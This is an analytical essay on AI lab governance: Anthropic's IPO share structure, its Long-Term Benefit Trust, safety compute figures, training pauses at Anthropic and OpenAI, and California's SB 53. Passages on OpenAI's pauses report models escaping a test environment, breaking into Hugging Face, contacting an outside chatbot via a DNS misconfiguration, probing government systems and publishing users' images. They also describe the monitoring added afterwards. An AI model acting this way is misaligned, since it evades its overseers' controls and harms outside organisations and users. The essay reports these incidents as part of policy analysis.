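Other passages could help someone who wants to delay a model. Anthropic warns that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the draft's warning that the company's structure may lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". If Anthropic postpones a model and the shares fall, its directors can point out that it warned buyers this might happen. OpenAI gave its early investors a similar warning, but they still pressed for Altman's return.

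The public purpose can also justify moving quickly. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic argued in the draft that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer. A director who believes this can approve an early release for the sake of the mission, without considering the share price.

The S-1 also describes contracts that make delays expensive. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI unit by 2029. Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expected in December 2026. That is about 55% of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, which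 limits the risk, but the notice period alone could cost more than $9 billion.

### Anthropic's position on slowing down

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. This fits both the February policy and what the company did after Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

Ten days after that call, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company said a slower pace was meant for future models that could fully automate AI research, not for today's. This is consistent, since Anthropic thought existing safeguards were inadequate only for those future models. It also lets the company keep selling each new model until it decides the next one is too dangerous.

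Amodei went further on the day Anthropic listed. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that the company would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He attached no condition about rivals. If Anthropic follows this statement, it has in effect restored the promise it withdrew in February. But the statement is harder to check than the old policy. It doesn't specify a dangerous capability, a required safeguard or anyone outside the company who would judge whether confidence was justified.

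### How much computing power goes to safety

In the September draft, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive". It said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff, and that the returns on safety were unclear. Wang and Soni report that the company didn't say how much it was spending on safety. Without a figure, shareholders can't tell whether it is cutting safety work to improve a quarter's results.

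Anthropic had published a partial measure on 17 September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work includes alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations.

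The 6% figure understates safety work because Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If another 5% of the total fell into this group, 11% of the computing power helped with safety to some degree. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a large model, so 6% of the computing power doesn't mean 6% of the researchers or the budget.

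Safety's share of computing power in a single week can be misleadingly high or low. Suppose safety teams always use 6 units, and all research together uses 100. If a big training run raises the total to 150, the safety share drops to 4%, although safety teams are using as much as before. If the run ends and the total falls to 60, the share rises to 10% without any extra safety work.

The 6% isn't directly comparable to the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, or to the 1% to 2% that the team reportedly got, so these figures don't show which company did more. OpenAI's figures are shares of the company's computing power for one team, while Anthropic's is a share of research computing for all its safety work.

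It would be more useful to know whether Anthropic's share fell as the IPO approached, but one measurement can't show that. Anthropic has said it will publish these measures regularly, and it plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor them. A fall over several quarters, with no change in the definition, would be worth investigating.

### Who can overrule the Trust now

For the IPO, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes, which separate votes from money:

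| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and founders and others who own ordinary shares | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters | No |
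| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | No general votes | Yes |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. According to Mowshowitz, the Class F share keeps 50.1% of these votes even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each founder has one vote on how to vote the share, so any four of the seven can decide the result.

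The Tech Portal reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei directly, but if they lost confidence in him, they could elect directors who would. They could also elect directors who would refuse to release a particular model. Either route takes longer than a direct veto, so a trustee who learns of a problem a week before a launch may be too late to stop it.

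According to Mowshowitz, founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees get their votes from Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Under the original failsafe, outside investors' votes could help change the Trust. The new arrangement gives much more of that power to people who work at Anthropic.

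This protects the trustees fairly well from Amazon, Google or a hostile shareholder, but much less well from an alliance of executives and staff like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign, but if Anthropic's founders and staff disagreed with the Trust over a delayed model, they could use their votes and stay in their jobs.

Tying employees' votes to charity may reduce this danger, because the people with the most votes have given up the most personal wealth. But their charities would still receive more money if the share price rose, so an employee who has pledged $10 million of shares to fight malaria could object to a costly delay for unselfish reasons.

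The trustees may not want to fight over a model's safety in any case. Mowshowitz regards the Trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has appointed the economist Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. People with such backgrounds can recognise a careless board, but they would probably need outside experts to judge whether a model had passed its tests, so the power to request a review of a risk report is useful. The trustees can also object publicly in their commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to issue every year.

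The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

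The founders' control will end when most of them have left. The Class F share will then disappear, and the employees' Class E shares will expire with it. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. A shareholder who disliked the company's caution therefore couldn't replace the whole board at one annual meeting. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the founders' control ends.

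### What public shareholders can do

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had announced on 10 November 2026. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). So the warnings about extinction, the Trust and the founders' majority didn't deter enough buyers to prevent a successful sale.

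Anthropic's governance structure may have lowered the price of its offering. Axios had suggested in June that the company's public purpose might do so. The offer valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar rights, down from the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. But the Nasdaq index fell by more than 11% over the same period amid worries about an AI bubble, so the governance structure may not explain any of the difference.

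The new shareholders can't outvote the founders or choose or remove the trustees. But if they dislike a delay, they can sell, which would push down the price of the shares Anthropic uses to raise capital and pay staff.

A lower share price would also affect the founders personally. Each held between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares on 30 September, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together they sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO for about $1.9 billion. After giving away 80% of the $20 billion, a founder would keep about $4 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $400 million of their own money and $1.6 billion of the money they had pledged to others.

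## Have labs ever slowed down at their investors' expense?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November 2026, the day Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI also stopped training its strongest models twice in 2026 and postponed its IPO. These decisions are evidence that funders don't always make labs hurry. But both companies could afford to wait, and OpenAI stopped training only after its models had got into other people's systems.

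| Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | February to June 2026 | Cyber safeguards weren't ready | General release in June |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | At least two weeks in August | The July break-in at Hugging Face | Training restarted and Astra launched |
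| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 25 September to 1 October | A model had reached the internet | Training resumed offline |
| OpenAI | Its IPO | Until 2027 at the earliest | Safety concerns | It raised money privately in November |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | November to January, or longer | Better security and alignment, with no incident | Still on hold in early December |

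### Anthropic's four months with Mythos

Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them before then. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

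This is the strongest example of restraint in the table, because no known disaster forced Anthropic to wait four months. It also gave up sales shortly before it submitted its first draft S-1, when good results would have been especially useful. But Anthropic could afford the delay, because its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Revenue could have grown faster, but investors had little reason to complain about growth of almost 150%.

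Amodei described the delay while defending Anthropic against criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group. He listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially, including the delay, its clash with the US Department of War and its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. A lab that turns away a customer loses revenue but can still launch its next model on schedule, so such a refusal is weak evidence of how the lab would respond to pressure over a launch date.

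In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. He also reproduces Calvin's competing list, which includes $500 billion in computing deals and the withdrawal of the promise to pause. The two lists are compatible, since a company can give up months of sales on one model while buying the computers to build the next one faster.

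### OpenAI's two training pauses

Heath reported that OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios reported that the main pause, in reinforcement learning for models meant for release, lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than a week later.

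In September, another research model used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A model monitoring the training caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links OpenAI's training pause to agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites. By then, OpenAI's models had accessed four Australian government systems and published 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026).

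The second pause lasted six days. OpenAI could still sell the models it had already trained, and Le Recul reports that the company released a new model four days after announcing the suspension. A pause in training delays unreleased products, so any effect on sales may not appear for months.

The safeguards OpenAI added will probably cost more than the pauses. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, in an environment OpenAI later described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, which can halt any research model within 35 seconds and blocks all requests to its frontier research models if Control Room itself fails. The extra monitoring OpenAI added after the Hugging Face break-in also makes every later training run slower or more expensive.

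### The IPO that OpenAI put off

Sam Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety, and that "we don't feel pressure on that" (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*). Investors who had hoped to sell their shares would have to wait.

But OpenAI had already been leaning towards a later date. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027, though she didn't rule out an earlier listing, according to Financial Express. Its finances were another reason to wait. Between the first and second quarters, OpenAI's revenue grew by $1 billion to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew by $3 billion to $12.3 billion. With those results, it might have postponed its share sale even if nobody had been worried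 about safety.

OpenAI could also afford the delay. It raised $122 billion in March, enough to cover about 11 quarters of adjusted operating losses at the third-quarter level of $10.9 billion. That estimate assumes OpenAI received the whole sum, and it leaves out the company's other large bills. By November, OpenAI was raising money again and had lowered its target. Altman's claim that it felt no pressure was more believable in September than it would have been in November.

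Postponing the IPO didn't delay any model, but it may have helped safety, because a private company doesn't have to publish quarterly results. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June, it said some of what it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On the weekend that Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that labs must slow the improvement of their models so safety work can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

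Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anybody effectively or act independently, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks even an extra year or two of studying today's models, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that a delay only postpones the danger, but it depends on labs using the time for safety research.

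Amodei's plan has three steps. Labs would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Amodei argued that coordination would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Under such an agreement, Anthropic's investors would give up much less than if the company slowed down alone.

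Altman agreed, and told Fortune that OpenAI and other labs might be close to announcing an agreement. Financial Express reported that Elon Musk also called for a more deliberate approach that weekend. The governments whose help Amodei wanted were less receptive. Donald Trump responded that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering, according to Barmann.

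By late November, Amodei was asking for a US law on frontier AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed five principles for it, including risk assessments, mandatory testing and a limit on using AI to build its own successors. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

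A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, UA.News reported. The two companies had therefore publicly accepted different limits.

Some critics suspect that such rules would protect the companies proposing them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only labs with large legal teams could comply, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection. But a small company that caught up with the leading labs would suddenly face the full cost of complying, so investors in those labs could still benefit.

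### A delay that shareholders didn't punish

Anthropic's own delay affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

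The cost is hard to estimate but could run to billions of dollars. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) cites an estimate by GF Securities that Anthropic's annualised revenue will rise from about $81 billion at the end of October to $89 billion in December. If the delay eventually set the company's growth back by about the same period, its annualised revenue would be roughly $8 billion lower than planned until it caught up. The true figure is probably lower, because much of the growth comes from models already on sale. It could be higher if customers left for a competitor and never returned.

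Work on new models did not stop entirely. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that rate, a lab that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the old pace.

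Anthropic's shares may have risen for reasons besides the delay. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy them. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions rumours of strong November sales and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. Any of these could have outweighed investors' disappointment about the delay.

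The delay wasn't entirely new information either. Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had disclosed it in its S-1 on 26 October, writing that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". People who bought shares in the IPO could have known this, and still paid a price above the range Anthropic had first announced.

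The date also shows that Anthropic made the decision before it received the money from its IPO. It wasn't short of cash, but it was about to ask the public to buy its shares. A company in that position might have preferred to announce that its next model was on schedule.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the pause. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when the safety work is good enough to continue. A false statement in an S-1 could bring a lawsuit, so the delay is probably real. Its length is less certain, because a company can set an optimistic date and later describe an ordinary delay as caution. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten days before its shares began trading.

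### Restraint before and after harm

OpenAI paused training after its models had already caused trouble. By then, customers, officials and probably many investors expected it to respond, so carrying on would have hurt the company too. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit came after the pauses, but OpenAI could have foreseen legal trouble in July, when its models broke into another company. A shareholder who cared only about profit might have wanted training to stop until OpenAI had fixed the problem.

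Delaying before an incident costs a lab as much as delaying after one, but few people demand it. Anthropic's delay of Mythos and its later pretraining delay are therefore better evidence that a lab can put safety ahead of quick returns. The pretraining delay is the less clear-cut case. Amodei said that no incident at Anthropic had caused it, but in September he had urged all labs to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to them. He also acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

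Anthropic had other reasons to look cautious. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. If he is right, employees can push a lab towards caution as well as towards a profitable launch, and a delay may help Anthropic keep people it can't easily replace.

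Anthropic's concern for safety may still be sincere. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. He is more worried about Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic concludes that AI can't be built safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how the company would know. Even a lab with patient investors and honest leaders could continue for too long if its tests missed the danger.

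### Were funders or rivals the bigger obstacle?

Rivals seem to have been a bigger obstacle to slowing down than funders, at least for Anthropic in November 2026. Anthropic had more money than ever, which should have been enough to make it wait if funders were the main obstacle. It delayed one training run by six weeks, but for a longer and more general slowdown it asked for a law that would bind its competitors. Amodei also measured what Anthropic lost from the Mythos and pretraining delays mainly by its lead over other labs. OpenAI's complaint that suspending training made it lose ground to competitors also suggests that rivals were the bigger obstacle.

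Google is a useful comparison because its parent company makes large profits and depends much less on new investors. If the need to raise money were the main reason labs rush, Google should find it easiest to slow down. Yet it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This suggests that fundraising isn't the main reason, but doesn't prove it, because a company can release models often and still test them properly.

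The two causes also reinforce each other. Money already raised may remove a funder's immediate threat, but a lab with enough for three years still has to worry about coming second, because investors will compare it with whichever lab is ahead in the fourth. OpenAI's shareholders, for example, were disappointed by its progress against Anthropic. Funders who reward only the leader make the race between labs worse, as the race model described earlier suggests.

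If Anthropic's tests are still unsatisfactory in January, whether it delays again will provide some evidence. A delay just after a competitor launched a better model would show that Anthropic can resist competition. A delay after its shares had fallen sharply, while its competitors were quiet, would be better evidence that it can resist investors. One decision couldn't settle the question, but several under different conditions could begin to distinguish the effects of the two pressures.

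A law that made every leading lab wait 60 to 90 days would be a stronger test. Labs that had hurried mainly because of competition should accept the wait fairly easily, since their rivals would face it too. If they still sought exemptions before funding rounds or quarterly results, money would be the more likely reason. For a clean test, the law would also have to cover foreign competitors, since a US lab might otherwise be worried about a Chinese one.

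Internal documents could show the cause more directly. California's lawsuit might bring OpenAI's messages and board papers into court, including any that discuss a test schedule and a funding round together. For future launches, a lab could give its original test schedule to an outside evaluator before it starts talking to investors, and record the reason for every later change. Shortening the tests the day after a competitor's announcement would suggest rivalry, while shortening them after a meeting with investors, when competitors' plans hadn't changed, would be much stronger evidence of pressure from funders.

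## Which safeguards protect safety decisions from funders?

OpenAI's directors were legally free to ignore their investors in November 2023, but they gave way within five days. Their powers protected them from being voted out by shareholders but not from a mass resignation by staff. A safeguard can fail because it doesn't cover every form of pressure, or because the people under pressure can remove it. Many safeguards at AI labs are also so new that nobody knows how they would work in a crisis.

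### Guardians who do too much

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors are mission guardians, whom investors don't choose and who can put a company's mission above profit. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs money and they gain nothing by fighting its investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and a company can't reward them for benefiting humanity when it can't measure the benefit. Guardians may therefore harm both investors and the mission.

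The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice-cream maker. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. The board could overrule Unilever to protect the brand and its "social mission", while Unilever ran operations and finance. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private.

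In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the brand wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised boycotts, and the board and Unilever went to court. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, though the dispute may not explain the whole fall. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the board wanted.

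Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who dismissed Altman nearly wiped out the investors, but he returned, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

### A switch that shareholders can pull

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's original failsafe, which they call a "kill switch" and which lets shareholders change the Trust. Trustees could expect most shareholders to put up with a six-week delay, but they could expect to lose their positions if they tried to close the company over a vague worry, so they probably wouldn't try. The kill switch therefore protects investors, and it may also protect the mission by keeping trustees out of a fight they would lose.

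Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this safeguard makes guardians more likely to do too little, because cautious trustees will avoid anything that might provoke shareholders. They expect shareholders to hold back if humanity is really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism. But the trustees and shareholders would probably be arguing about whether the danger was real.

Anthropic's IPO also changed who can overrule the Trust. Founders and employees can now do so together, so outside investors have less protection from the trustees than Fried and Reiter suggested in May 2026, before Anthropic published its S-1.

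Even a majority on the board may not be enough to control every decision. Under Anthropic's charter before the IPO, some decisions could require the support of either 61% of the directors or a particular director whom investors had chosen. The Trust's four appointees made up only 57% of the seven-member board. Anthropic hasn't published the agreement that lists those decisions.

### How far three companies can prove the point

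Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had guardians whom investors couldn't remove, and both had a crisis. Two cases are little evidence that such arrangements usually fail. Even if only 22% of such companies were bound to fail, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that the first two both did. Ben & Jerry's arrangement also lasted almost twice as long as OpenAI has existed, and it broke down over a foreign conflict, not a dangerous product.

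Fried and Reiter set aside some successful companies that look like counterexamples. They exclude the chocolate maker Hershey, which a trust controls, and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, because both bodies depend on the company's profits for their own work and so seldom have reason to oppose investors. Bodies with a mission also control Bosch and Patagonia, but these companies have no outside investors to disappoint. The exclusions are reasonable, but they leave very few cases to learn from.

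Another possible explanation for the two failures is that someone else controlled what the guardians needed. Unilever ran the ice-cream business, and OpenAI's staff could take their skills to Microsoft. This also supports giving guardians a narrow veto over releases, like the one the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee now has.

Fried and Reiter say they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, but suggest the reason may be the failsafe, the company's youth, or the particular people in charge. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. He told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

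### Do profit caps and special legal forms help?

Weiss doubts that OpenAI's old profit caps could have made its investors more careful. A cap limits what investors earn from their shares, but many of them also profit in other ways. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the funding for generative AI start-ups. A cloud company can earn more from selling computing power to a lab than from its shares in the lab. Altman reportedly had interests in companies that did business with OpenAI or discussed doing so, including the fusion energy start-up Helion.

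A cap can even turn an investor against safety. In Weiss's example, a start-up is worth $100 million and two investors own half each. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because of its cost. An investor without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. The effect on the other investor depends on the cap:

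| Cap on the investor's payout | Payout if the value falls | Payout if the value rises | Average gain from the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | $2.5 million |

With a $50 million cap, the investor can lose from the safety feature but can't gain from it. This is a real problem, but the same investor would also oppose a reckless launch with the same odds and payoffs. Caps discourage every kind of gamble, and at an AI lab, launches are more often gambles than safety features are. Weiss accepts that the pressure to remove OpenAI's caps suggests they were low enough to matter.

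Weiss argues that special legal forms add little because directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation already have plenty of freedom. They can argue that an unsafe product would be bad for business in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest, and venture funds rarely sue founders because other founders would then avoid them. With an unusual structure, investors may also demand cheaper shares, and employees may prefer a rival whose shares have no cap.

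This argument is more convincing for a start-up than for a listed company. A venture fund worries about its reputation among founders, but a hedge fund that bought Anthropic's shares last week may not. Gadinis's Twitter example also shows that a high enough bid can oblige ordinary directors to sell, which leaves them less freedom.

The best case for such structures comes from Not For Private Gain, the group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Its members agree that a public benefit corporation's duties are "toothless in practice". According to Weiss, they point out that only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce those duties, and that nobody is known to have done so in Delaware. They value a nonprofit parent because it can dismiss directors and executives, and because attorneys general can supervise it. Weiss replies that contracts could give outsiders similar powers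 over an ordinary company, and that formal powers don't reliably show who has influence.

OpenAI's history supports the critics on one important point, because its directors planned to give up the nonprofit's control and the attorneys general stopped them. A contract might not have survived, since the people who signed it could have agreed to cancel it. The protection isn't permanent, though. Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change their terms because the structure was hurting its IPO price.

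### Who can stop a release inside the lab?

A board may not hear about a shortened test until after the launch, so a lab also needs safeguards closer to the testing. The simplest is to give the authority to release a model to people outside the team that sells it. If a testing manager reports to the head of product, any request for a delay goes to someone with a sales target. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works across teams, but it can only make recommendations.

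The people with this authority need the right skills. Weiss compares an AI system that controls nuclear missiles with one that recommends music. Anybody can see how bad a failure of the missile system would be, but judging how likely it is takes technical knowledge. The music system is easier to understand, but its effects on culture are harder to foresee. Decisions about dangerous AI models often resemble the missile case, so a well-meaning outsider may not know enough to make them. Insiders know more but usually own shares. A lab could pay its release officers in cash so that they don't lose money if a release is delayed.

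Labs can also require safety evidence before training continues. In a ten-week training run, for example, a lab might have to show after weeks three and six that its monitoring works and that the model is no more capable than expected. If testers run out of time, training stops until they finish, whereas under an ordinary schedule it continues unless somebody objects. Such a rule might have made OpenAI justify its low estimate of the capabilities of the model that later helped break into Hugging Face. OpenAI said in September that it was working on such a framework, but the company could still relax its own checkpoints if money ran short.

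A reserved budget needs similarly precise terms. OpenAI could have kept its four-year promise of 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team by providing nothing for three years and 80% in the fourth. A monthly minimum would have exposed the shortfall much sooner, provided the lab published what the team received or gave the figures to someone outside the company.

If these rules fail, an employee who sees managers drop a promised test can still report it without the board's support. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). But an analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, which is a significant gap if a lab hires outside specialists for its most sensitive tests.

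### What California requires of every large lab

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets these deadlines:

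| Duty of a large developer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Review it at least once a year |
| Publish any important change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days |
| Publish a summary of a new model's risk assessments and their results | No later than release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from models in internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
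| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The law makes it harder for a funder to push a lab into breaking its own rules. If a lab's framework requires a test, a manager can tell an impatient investor that skipping it would be illegal. The law also forbids seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well a large developer follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban covers some premature claims that might help a lab raise money.

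But each lab writes its own framework, and the law neither sets a minimum length for testing nor requires labs to get permission before weakening their frameworks. As the law is written, a lab could drop a test, release a model a week later and publish its reasons three weeks after that. Critics could then hold the lab to account, but the model would already be in use.

The penalties are small for the largest labs. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A lab might worry more about its reputation, or about lawsuits from shareholders if it had told them it was following the law.

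The final law also omits third-party audits. A draft described by the California State Assembly would have required them annually, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* confirms that the law is narrower than the initial proposals, which included such audits. Without them, the state depends heavily on what labs and their employees choose to tell it.

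The reporting rules could leave out a serious warning. They cover critical incidents, which include a loss of control that causes death or injury, some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count as a critical incident, even though it led OpenAI to pause training.

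The revenue threshold creates another gap. A new lab might raise $5 billion, train a very capable model and still have no sales. It would have to publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but not write a safety framework. It would also depend on its investors much more than an established lab with paying customers does. A threshold that counted money raised as well as revenue would cover such a lab.

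New York's legislature approved a measure similar to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The resulting RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Similar rules in a second state give labs less reason to leave California to avoid the law.

### Why a common rule makes caution cheaper

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at only one or two labs would bring little benefit, because other labs would rush to take up whatever those labs gave up. Guardians would bring more benefit under a rule that applied to all labs.

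A law that makes every lab wait can make extra testing worthwhile even when a lab would lose money by waiting alone. Suppose an extra month of testing would save a lab $100 million, on average, by preventing accidents. If only that lab waits, it loses $400 million in sales because customers switch to its rivals, which leaves it $300 million worse off. If every lab waits, it loses only $50 million in sales and ends up $50 million better off. Investors also have less reason to punish a lab for a delay that the law imposes on all its competitors, because they learn nothing bad about the lab from it.

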